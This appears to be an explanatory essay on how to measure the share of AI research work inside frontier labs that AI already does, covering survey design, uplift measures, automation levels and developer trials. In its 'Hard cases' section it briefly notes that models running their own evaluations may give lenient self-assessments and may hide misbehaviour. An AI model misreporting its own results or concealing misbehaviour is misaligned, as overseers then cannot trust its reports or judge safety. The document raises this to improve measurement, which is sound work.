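# Measuring How Much Research Work Inside AI Labs Is Already Done by AI

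## The question and the survey terms it needs

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They increasingly use those models in their own AI R&D, meaning the research, coding, experiments and evaluation that go into building new models. In 2026 the labs published several figures that seem to show how much of that work AI already does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Four months later, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour days of an AI agent's running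 time) for every workday of human labour.

An outsider who wants one dependable figure can get it from the staff who do the work or from the records their tools leave. The staff know most, but they may misjudge what AI did, play it down, or exaggerate it. The problem is therefore one of survey design, which means deciding what to ask, whom to ask, how to protect them, and what to check their answers against.

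### How a lab builds a model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Much of the work at a lab goes into finding out which changes to training make the next model better. Using a classification from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI sorts this work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

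Suppose a team wants its model to make fewer mistakes when it repairs software. Someone first decides that this is worth a month of people's time and some of the lab's computing power. Someone then designs an experiment, perhaps training one copy of the model on a new collection of broken programs and another on the old data for comparison. The team builds the experiment by writing the code and assembling the collection. Running it can be as simple as starting a program, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that in a large run researchers have to distribute the work across many machines and watch for signs of failure, sometimes intervening during the run. The team then analyses whether the new data helped and whether anything else got worse, and communicates the result to whoever decides what goes into the lab's main training run.

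People draw the lines between these phases in different places. Chan and colleagues count writing code as part of designing an experiment, while Epoch AI's scheme puts it under building. Anthropic uses only two broad categories, engineering and research, and counts interpreting results as research. A figure for how much "research" AI does therefore depends on which scheme the lab uses.

Until about 2025, researchers in this process mostly used AI as a chatbot, asking it for a few lines of code and pasting them into an editor. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. An agent asked to find out why a training run is slow opens the files, runs the code, reads the error message, changes a line and tries again. It may also start other agents to do parts of the job. In one case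 Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the same work would normally take two to three days.

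One agent, or a group of them, can cover several phases. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed and ran every experiment. Their success was measured on a scale from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% of that gap, while two human researchers recovered about 23% over roughly a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

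Stories like these are informative, but they are selected examples. In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, found that AI's contributions to AI R&D were difficult to size against human effort and that reporting of them was biased towards successes. Ordinary work looks less impressive in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, described in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), where agents waiting for a person to respond accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

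Most of this activity leaves traces in telemetry, the records that tools produce automatically, such as how long an agent ran, how many tokens it used (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write), which code changes went in, and when someone launched an experiment. OpenAI used telemetry to calculate that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using the models at a rate of more than $600 a day, at the prices outside customers pay. It also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest point since tracking began in January 2025. Neither figure relied on anyone's memory. But OpenAI describes some such indicators as easy to gather and hard to interpret, and its measures cover most but not all agent use. Telemetry also misses whiteboard conversations, where researchers presumably make many of their decisions.

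### Who wants the number, and why benchmarks do not supply it

Forecasters want this measurement because of a possible feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research further. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models predict that this kind of automation could compress many years of progress into months. Any such forecast needs the labs' current level of automation as an input.

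In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with a model named Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true gain of that size would be reason to expect far more capable AI much sooner, and calls better measurement "hard but doable". Redwood guesses that AI progress as a whole would run at double speed if staff worked about five times faster. Anthropic estimates that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, where uplift is how many times more a person achieves with AI than without it. There are therefore two disputes, about how large the gain is and about what a gain of a given size would do, and a survey can help only with the first.

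Regulators need the number because a rule with a threshold requires a measurement. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds for automated AI R&D activities that are likely to pose severe risks, and giving labs incentives to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. Chan and colleagues list other decisions that depend on the same data, including what companies should have to report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement. The labs say they want disclosure too. OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what labs know and what the public knows.

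There are many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring. One of METR's tasks, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to write custom code for graphics chips that speeds up a Python program for testing trading strategies on past data, without losing any of the program's functions. METR hired programmers to attempt its tasks and timed them, and this one takes a person about eight hours. Anthropic says that in March 2024 its models could do software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later they could do tasks that take 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models are progressing fast in the abilities that matter for AI R&D, and that this progress is getting harder to measure.

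These facts show what a model can do with a well-defined job, but not how often researchers at a lab give it such jobs or whether they keep the result. Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks mostly test software engineering, with little on generating research ideas or choosing between them, and that it is unclear how much a high score translates into productivity given the frictions of a real workplace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two at the top of its benchmark index. Anthropic, which has an interest in promoting its benchmark scores, also says that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

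### Six survey terms

An estimand is the quantity that a study aims to estimate, defined by its unit, population and period. The question "How much research does AI do?" needs all three, as in "Of the experiments that one lab's research staff finished in the first week of October, what share did an agent launch?" The choice of unit can change the answer. If a team finished ten experiments that week, and people chose all ten but an agent launched nine, the agent's share is 90% of the launches and none of the choices. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI also use different units (code, R&D work and running time), so they could all be correct.

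Bias is the difference between what a method gives on average and the true value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, where E is the average over many repetitions of the same survey. Suppose researchers at a lab produce twice as much with AI but typically believe they produce three times as much. The survey will overestimate the multiplier by one, whether 50 people answer or 5,000. Anthropic's poll may well have this kind of bias, since the company expects that the true uplift in output was somewhat lower than the fourfold median. Nobody can work out how much lower from the poll alone.

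Chance produces a different kind of error. If a survey asks 100 randomly chosen researchers at a large lab whether an agent wrote most of their code last week, and 60 say yes, another 100 might have given 55 or 66. The standard error is the typical size of this variation between samples. For a share p in a random sample of n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or about five percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side of the survey's result is about 50% to 70% in this case. If the method has no bias, ranges calculated this way will contain the true share in roughly 95 of 100 such surveys.

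Asking 400 people instead of 100 halves the standard error but doesn't reduce the bias. A survey's typical error is √(bias² + standard error²), so a survey with a bias of ten points and a standard error of five is off by about 11 points, and quadrupling the sample only brings this down to a little over 10. Labs are small enough that a survey could realistically get answers from every researcher, which would eliminate the sampling error but leave the bias unchanged.

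The response rate is the proportion of people asked who reply. A low rate distorts the results only if those who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 200 of a lab's 500 researchers use agents heavily. The heavy users find the topic interesting and 120 of them reply, but only 60 of the other 300 do. The response rate is 180 out of 500, or 36%. Heavy users are 40% of the staff but 67% of the replies, so the results overstate heavy use even though all 180 people answered truthfully.

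A question is sensitive if an honest answer could lose the respondent something, such as a colleague's good opinion or a job. "Did you merge any code last month that no human had read?" is an example, because a researcher who did so has a motive to say no. Sensitivity depends on the workplace as well as the wording. One Anthropic employee in the study that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes spoke of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Under that pressure, admitting to using Claude very little may be just as awkward as admitting to merging unread code.

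A validation study tests a survey method on a question whose true answers the investigators know from another source. Suppose a survey asks 100 researchers whether they started an agent last Tuesday, and the lab's logs show that 70 did. Of those 70, 50 say yes, and so do 5 of the other 30. The survey result is therefore 55% when the true figure is 70%, an error of 15 points. Matching each person's answer to the logs shows that 20 people failed to report starting an agent and 5 reported starting one when they had not. The totals hide this because the two kinds of error partly cancel. This kind of test requires a record of the true answer, and no log records how long last week's work would have taken without AI.

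## What counts as work done by AI

"Work done by AI" can refer to at least six quantities. Four are shares, which cannot exceed 100%, and the other two are kinds of uplift, which has no upper limit.

| Estimand | Unit | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Line of code | Merged lines that AI wrote | All lines merged in the period |
| Share of tasks | Task | Tasks that AI did, by a stated rule | All tasks on a list, or all tasks finished |
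| Share of human-equivalent hours | Hour of a skilled person working without AI | Hours a person would have needed for what AI did | Hours a person would have needed for all the work |
| Share of value | Whatever the lab values | Worth of what AI did | Worth of all the work |
| Speed uplift | Hour | Time a set of tasks takes without AI | Time the same set takes with AI |
| Value uplift | Whatever the lab values | Worth of a period's work with AI | Worth of the same period's work without AI |

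AI's share of code is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it covers the least. It leaves out all research that isn't code, and it counts a line of throwaway script the same as a line in the main training program. Anthropic concedes that lines measure quantity over quality. The share also doesn't show whether the lab produces more. If researchers who used to write 1,000 lines a week now write 200 and an agent writes 800, AI's share is 80% and the amount of code hasn't changed. If they still write 1,000 and an agent adds 4,000, the share is again 80%, but there is five times as much code. Estimating research output from code requires an economic model, such as the one Kwa (2026) applied to Anthropic's line counts.

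Measuring the share of tasks done by AI requires a list of tasks and a rule for when AI has "done" one. People have no standard way to divide work into tasks, and how they divide it affects the result. A surveyor who splits coding into fifteen tasks and leaves planning as one will find more automation than a surveyor who does the opposite. A simple count also gives a ten-minute task the same weight as a two-week one.

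Human-equivalent hours account for differences in task size, but they have to be estimated. In February, METR (2026) did this for 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff. An AI judge, meaning an AI model that classifies or rates records of work, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. Work that the user rejected or abandoned counted as zero, as did setting up agents, which a person working alone would not need to do. Depending on the person, the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the hours actually spent. METR regards these as soft upper bounds, partly because its staff specialise and would have been faster than a generic engineer. The measure does not account for the value of the work, since an hour saved on a trivial tool counts the same as an hour saved on a decisive experiment.

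Agent running time is different from work done, because an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figure measures runtime, not discoveries or productivity, and OpenAI itself lists agent usage under the inputs to research.

The share of value, which seems to be what forecasters want, may not exist as a single number. When a researcher picks the question and an agent runs the experiment, the result depends on both, so each could be credited with all of it, for a total of 200%. It is easier to say how much less the lab would produce without AI. If value uplift is U, the fraction of output that depends on having AI is 1 − 1/U, or a third when U is 1.5. That third is not AI's share in the ordinary sense, because much more than two thirds of the output might disappear without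 the people.

### Uplift in speed and uplift in value

Speed uplift depends on which tasks the surveyor times. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes old tasks, which a person would do in a typical day before AI is available, from new tasks, which the same person chooses once it is. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the hours that a task takes without and with AI, and let x⁰ and x¹ be how many of each task the person does before and after. Then, summing over all tasks:

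- uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰
- uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The original day's work took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, an uplift of 1.41.

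Value uplift falls between the other two here. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that it always does if people divide their time to get the most value and if doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. The reasoning comes from the economics of price indices. Uplift on old tasks is too low because it ignores the gain from moving towards work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it assumes that, without AI, the person would have done a list of tasks that only makes sense with AI. METR notes that the order can reverse in practice, because people divide their time according to the uplift they believe they get, which may be wrong.

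The figures for old and new tasks can differ widely. In METR's more extreme example, AI makes pull requests five times faster, and the three figures become 1.67 for old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for new tasks. The gap grows without limit for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two writers began building personal apps once an agent could produce a working one at the first attempt. The agent cut months of work to minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

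Survey answers show a gap in the same direction. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers this spring. The median speed uplift they reported was 3, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. METR had expected a larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speed uplift for that week is at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, whatever the website is worth. METR guesses that staff answering Anthropic's surveys are also thinking of their new tasks, which would raise their answers.

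Controlled trials have the same problem. METR (2026), an update on METR's trial with open-source developers, reports that 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held some tasks back from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial's tasks therefore matched neither the work developers did before AI nor the work they do with it.

Redwood Research offers two ways to measure value uplift. "Serial labor acceleration" is the factor by which everyone at a company would have to speed up without AI to be as productive as they are with it. "Parallel labor acceleration" is the factor by which the company's staff would have to grow instead. Redwood considers a given factor of parallel acceleration much less useful than the same factor of serial acceleration, so the same AI assistance gets a higher number on the parallel measure. In April, Redwood's low-confidence guess for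 serial acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55, while the poll's median was four. Some of that difference may come from people answering different questions.

### Epoch AI's task list and automation levels

Economists who study automation usually take their tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task is roughly to solve problems involving computers. That covers nearly everything a lab researcher does, so nobody could rate how far AI has automated it. Broad tasks also mislead when AI speeds up only part of them. In METR's example, AI may make translating one paragraph into French five times faster without doing the same for all the work an interpreter does under the same O\*NET task.

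In June, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a finer list of more than 60 tasks, grouped under the same six phases that OpenAI uses, from deciding to communicating. Each phase is divided into subcategories, which for running are monitoring runs, keeping the computing clusters healthy, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It gave more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree most about those. It decided against arranging the list by stage of training because tasks like writing experiment code would have been repeated at every stage.

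Epoch AI then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The table illustrates these automation levels, AL0 to AL5, with invented examples for the task of watching a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong.

| Level | Meaning | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | A person watches the graphs and fixes whatever breaks |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally convenient | The person asks a chatbot what an error message means |
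| AL2 | AI speeds up parts; the person drives and reviews everything | An agent plots the logs and suggests causes; the person finds the fault and fixes it |
| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction | The person tells an agent which machine to test, then which setting to change, and decides when to restart |
| AL4 | AI leads from a high-level request; the person supervises and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, an agent finds a fault and prepares a restart, which the person approves |
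| AL5 | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent restarts the run at 3 a.m. and nobody looks until morning |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. A task can fall at several levels in the same week if an agent clears a full disk by itself but needs close direction when the model's error rate jumps for no obvious reason. Survey respondents therefore need to know whether to report the usual level or the highest. Averages are also hard to interpret because the levels are ranks, and the step from AL1 to AL2 may not be as big as the step from AL4 to AL5. A lab with half its tasks at AL1 and half at AL5 has the same average as a lab with every task at AL3, but only the first does half its tasks with hardly any people. Reporting the share of tasks at or above a chosen level avoids this problem.

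### One researcher's week

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours and finishes 20 tasks. Her hours below include the time she spends instructing agents and checking their work. The value column is in points, where one point is the value of an ordinary hour's work without AI.

| Work | Tasks | Level | Her hours | Hours without AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions, meetings, reading | 6 | AL0–AL1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
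| Experiment code, debugging, analysis | 9 | AL2–AL3 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Routine test runs, data cleaning, a results memo | 3 | AL4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| A dashboard and a project website | 2 | AL4 | 2 | 44 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | | 40 | 100 | 60 |

She merges 4,000 lines of code, of which agents wrote 3,400, so AI's share of the code is 85%. One agent running day and night from Monday to Friday logs 120 hours, three times her 40. AI leads 5 of the 20 tasks, or 25%. Without AI, she would have skipped the dashboard and the website, spent 24 hours on the choosing and the routine jobs, and finished half of the coding and analysis in the remaining 16. That week would have been worth 40 points instead of 60, so her value uplift is 60/40 = 1.5.

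All four figures are correct, and a lab could publish any of them as the amount of work AI does. The speed uplift also depends on which task list is used. Her new tasks take 40 hours with AI and would have taken 100 without it, an uplift of 2.5. The old list would take 27 hours with AI instead of 40, an uplift of 1.48. The 25% depends on how the tasks are weighted. The five tasks that AI leads take up 15% of her time but account for 56% of the human-equivalent hours, mostly because of a dashboard and a website worth 4 points out of 60.

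### Hard cases

That dashboard is an example of work nobody would have done without AI, which is common. According to METR's transcript study, Anthropic's internal survey put such work at 27% of what staff did with Claude. When one METR staff member labelled eight finished pieces of work, the equivalent of three and a half would not have been done otherwise, and these made up about 47% of the estimated hours all eight would have taken without AI. Counting such work in full inflates AI's share, but leaving it out may miss research that was previously too expensive to try. The safest course is to report it separately.

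Some tasks disappear once AI takes over. Epoch AI's example is the memo summarising key takeaways, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways of passing on results. Suppose that without AI, the researcher would have spent 12 hours of her 40-hour week on routine jobs, including 2 on the memo. If the surveyor deletes the memo, routine jobs drop from 30% of the week to 26% (10 of 38 hours), and automation seems to have decreased. A task that AI has made unnecessary should therefore stay on the list at AL5, but a task the lab no longer cares about can be removed when the list is next revised.

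When AI does a task, people often have to check the output, and this checking is new human work. Chan and colleagues expect people's part in research to shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. If a survey lists each check as a separate human task, every task AI takes over adds a human one, and the measured share of work done by AI may not change even as people do less of the original work. Checking time should therefore be counted as part of the task being checked. Estimates of time saved often omit it. Anthropic had Claude estimate from 100,000 conversations that AI cuts task time by 80%, but the estimate could not include the time people spent validating the answers afterwards. A task can also reach AL4 without saving any time if approving the result takes as long as producing it.

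When one agent supervises others, their total running time can overstate the work done. A lead agent and four subordinates that each run for eight hours log 40 agent-hours, but if a person could have done the job in an eight-hour day, the human-equivalent figure is 8 hours. Supervision should count as a separate task only if people had to do it before they used agents. Running more agents may still increase output. The METR employee with the highest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the other six, though METR cannot tell whether the extra tasks were as valuable.

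Labs may also let a model run its own evaluations. Evaluation is part of AI R&D, so if the model sets up the tests, runs them and writes the report for a person to approve, the task is at AL4, whether or not the report can be trusted. METR's rule that failed work counts as zero doesn't catch a lenient self-assessment, because it looks like a success. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems' attempts to hide misbehaviour could make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. A survey should count self-evaluation as automated work and record separately whether anyone independent checked the result.

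### When AI changes which work gets done

Several of these cases arise because having AI changes what work a company does. In a comment on the Redwood Research essay, a reader calls "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless because it ignores this change. If agents build many dashboards that take little effort to make, AI's share of the work rises with hardly any effect on research. The commenter prefers Redwood's serial and parallel measures but criticizes them too, since even people who worked much faster would not write as much code by hand as agents do.

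The objection holds for any share measured against all the work a lab did that week. One remedy is to fix the list of tasks in advance, as Anthropic does for the index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Additional dashboards then don't affect the result, because they aren't on the list. Another remedy is to ask staff about value directly, as METR does. This allows the work to change, but it requires people to imagine a month without AI.

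A fixed basket of tasks has its own faults. The mix of work within a task can change, so that "write analysis code" comes to include a lot of unneeded analysis. The list also becomes outdated, and Epoch AI admits that if AI systems make progress in ways unlike human research, a list drawn from human workflows would miss that progress entirely. The lab would have to revise the basket from time to time and measure both the old and new versions for one period, as statistical offices do with consumer prices.

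The share also does not convert directly into a productivity gain. Cunningham (2025) shows that a simple calculation that weights tasks by the time people spent on them before AI understates the gain when tasks can substitute for one another and overstates it when they depend on one another. Using weights from after AI reverses these errors. An analyst with both sets of weights can estimate how substitutable the tasks are, which is a reason to keep recording how staff spend their time after the basket is fixed.

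For all that, the basket answers a question a lab's staff can grasp: of the research work they used to do, how much does AI now do, and with how much supervision? The estimand is the share of a fixed basket of tasks, weighted by human time, at or above a stated automation level. In symbols,

S(L) = Σ wᵢ · 1[aᵢ ≥ L] / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of hours that the lab's research staff spent on task i in a reference period, aᵢ is the task's automation level in the period of the survey, and 1[aᵢ ≥ L] equals 1 if the task has reached level L and 0 if it hasn't. If the reference period is the invented researcher's week without AI, S(AL4) is 12/40, or 30%, and S(AL2) is 28/40, or 70%. A figure of this kind therefore means little unless the level and the reference period come with it.

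## Why staff may report too much or too little

A clear estimand doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Suppose a lab asks each researcher what share of their usual work AI now does at AL4 or above. A simple model of person i's answer is

yᵢ = tᵢ + mᵢ + sᵢ + oᵢ + qᵢ

where yᵢ is the answer, tᵢ is the true share, and the other four terms are errors with different causes:

- mᵢ is honest misperception, the difference between what the person sincerely believes and the truth.
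- sᵢ is self-protective misreporting, a change the person makes because of what others might think of them.
- oᵢ is outcome-motivated misreporting, a change the person makes to push the published total up or down. It would remain even if nobody could ever trace the answer.
- qᵢ is questionnaire pressure, a change that the wording, the answer options or the order of the questions produces in someone with nothing to hide or gain.

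Each error can be positive or negative, and the survey's bias is the sum of the four average errors.

Errors with different causes can offset one another, so removing one can make a survey less accurate. Suppose the true average is 30%. Staff overestimate it by 8 points because they remember the agents' most impressive runs. They subtract 10 points because they don't want to look replaceable, add 5 to please investors, and add another 2 because the question follows a list of AI's achievements. The average answer is 35%, which is 5 points too high. If the lab then makes the survey anonymous and staff stop subtracting the 10 points, the average rises to 45%, which is 15 points too high. The lab can't tell from the two averages that the anonymous survey is less accurate.

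The model is a simplification. The errors may depend on one another, because someone who is unsure of the truth can slant an answer more easily than someone who knows it exactly. If the question is about uplift, the errors are more likely to multiply than to add, so an analyst would apply the same model to logarithms.

### Honest misperception and METR's developer trials

The clearest evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from a randomised trial of tools from the first half of 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin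 flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, and they noted how long each task took, including changes after a colleague's review.

The developers finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed their speed uplift (time without AI divided by time with it) was 1.25, but it was 0.84. Economists and machine-learning experts also predicted time savings, of 39% and 38%.

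The developers had some ability to judge time. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, and the measured slowdown itself relies on the times they reported for each job. They went wrong in comparing each job with a version of it that they never did, and questions about uplift require the same comparison.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI and the developers' deep knowledge of their own code. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, though the trial did not test this directly.

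The slowdown is now out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. It applies to 16 people using old tools on large, mature projects, and the researchers warned against generalising from it at the time. The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant, because newer tools don't make it any easier to imagine a job done without them, but its size may be quite different at a frontier lab in 2026. METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

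Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. The new trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers, with a 95% range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% cut, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both ranges include no effect, and METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low.

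The main reason is selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Many of those who joined held back some of their tasks, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

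Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. The true saving is 38%, but if the developer withholds those four jobs from the trial, the measured saving is 10%. The reanalysis in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) suggests a similar pattern. It estimates a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit. If that difference is real, developers could partly predict where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

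A frontier lab would have the same trouble, and it would probably be worse. The researchers who rely most on agents would be the least willing to give them up for a month, so the experiment that could best measure staff's honest misperceptions is hardest to run where AI does the most work. Agents also make work harder to time. Several developers in METR's follow-up worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long either task had taken.

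Staff may also report too little without meaning to. A researcher may not know that a colleague's agent cleaned the data she used or wrote the library her experiment depends on. If the lab asks her how much AI contributed, she will leave that work out.

### Hiding AI use and showing it off

People have some reason to hide their use of AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier and more replaceable, and were less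 willing to disclose which tool they had used. In the second, 1,215 people rated descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

Programmers can also be judged less competent for using AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers identical code and varied only what they were told about how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average.

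A field experiment found evidence that people act on this fear. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay, and for some workers the evaluator could see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Those workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator saw only accuracy. They were also less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%), although they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy. Their main worry was that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement.

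Being watched made these freelancers use AI less, so in the model tᵢ changed as well as yᵢ. A lab that announces it will monitor AI use may therefore change the quantity it wants to measure.

Surveys of students suggest that people also understate their AI use when asked. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 students about themselves and their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%, according to the University of Chicago. Many students in a second survey attributed the difference to shame. But students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as the public broadcaster KQED points out, so the 30-point gap doesn't directly measure concealment.

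This stigma may not exist at a frontier lab. In the third experiment Dolan describes, participants acted as managers, and those who often used AI themselves tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth, the penalty disappeared when the task was clearly suited to AI. The participants were judging strangers online, whereas lab staff are heavy AI users judging people they know, often on work that suits AI very well. The pressure to hide AI use is probably weak for routine coding and stronger for choosing research directions, where a researcher's reputation depends on judgement.

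Employers that reward visible AI use can push staff to report too much. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that Meta's head of personnel told staff "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. One employee then built a leaderboard of token use among the company's 85,000 staff, with titles such as "Token Legend" for people near the top. Some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. OpenAI also has a leaderboard, and the person at the top used 210 billion tokens in one week in March.

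At Amazon, staff reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Roytburg (2026) adds in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told them the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching it anyway. Such a promise doesn't stop staff from misreporting to protect themselves unless they believe it. Meta and Amazon later scrapped the internal tracking, according to Fortune (2026). Staff at Anthropic have less of this incentive, since the company says it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write.

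Competition can also make people secretive about AI use they are proud of. DORA, a research programme on software teams, has heard of developers who keep their most effective AI methods from colleagues to outdo them. Such a developer might use many tokens but give a vague or modest answer in a survey that colleagues will read.

Whether staff protect themselves by overreporting or underreporting AI use therefore depends on the question. Staff under pressure to adopt AI may say yes too often when asked whether they used agents last week, but no too often when asked whether an agent chose their last experiment. If a survey adds the two answers into one index, these errors could cancel out and make the index look accurate even though it is wrong on both questions.

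### What depends on the total

Staff at frontier labs have several reasons to care about the published figure, which could lead them to misreport. One is that a lab's safety policy may attach consequences to it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for automated R&D. The company would reach it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observed or expected AI progress at double the earlier rate and the automation of research was plausibly a substantial cause.

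The baseline is the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D, or the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Doubling the baseline means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

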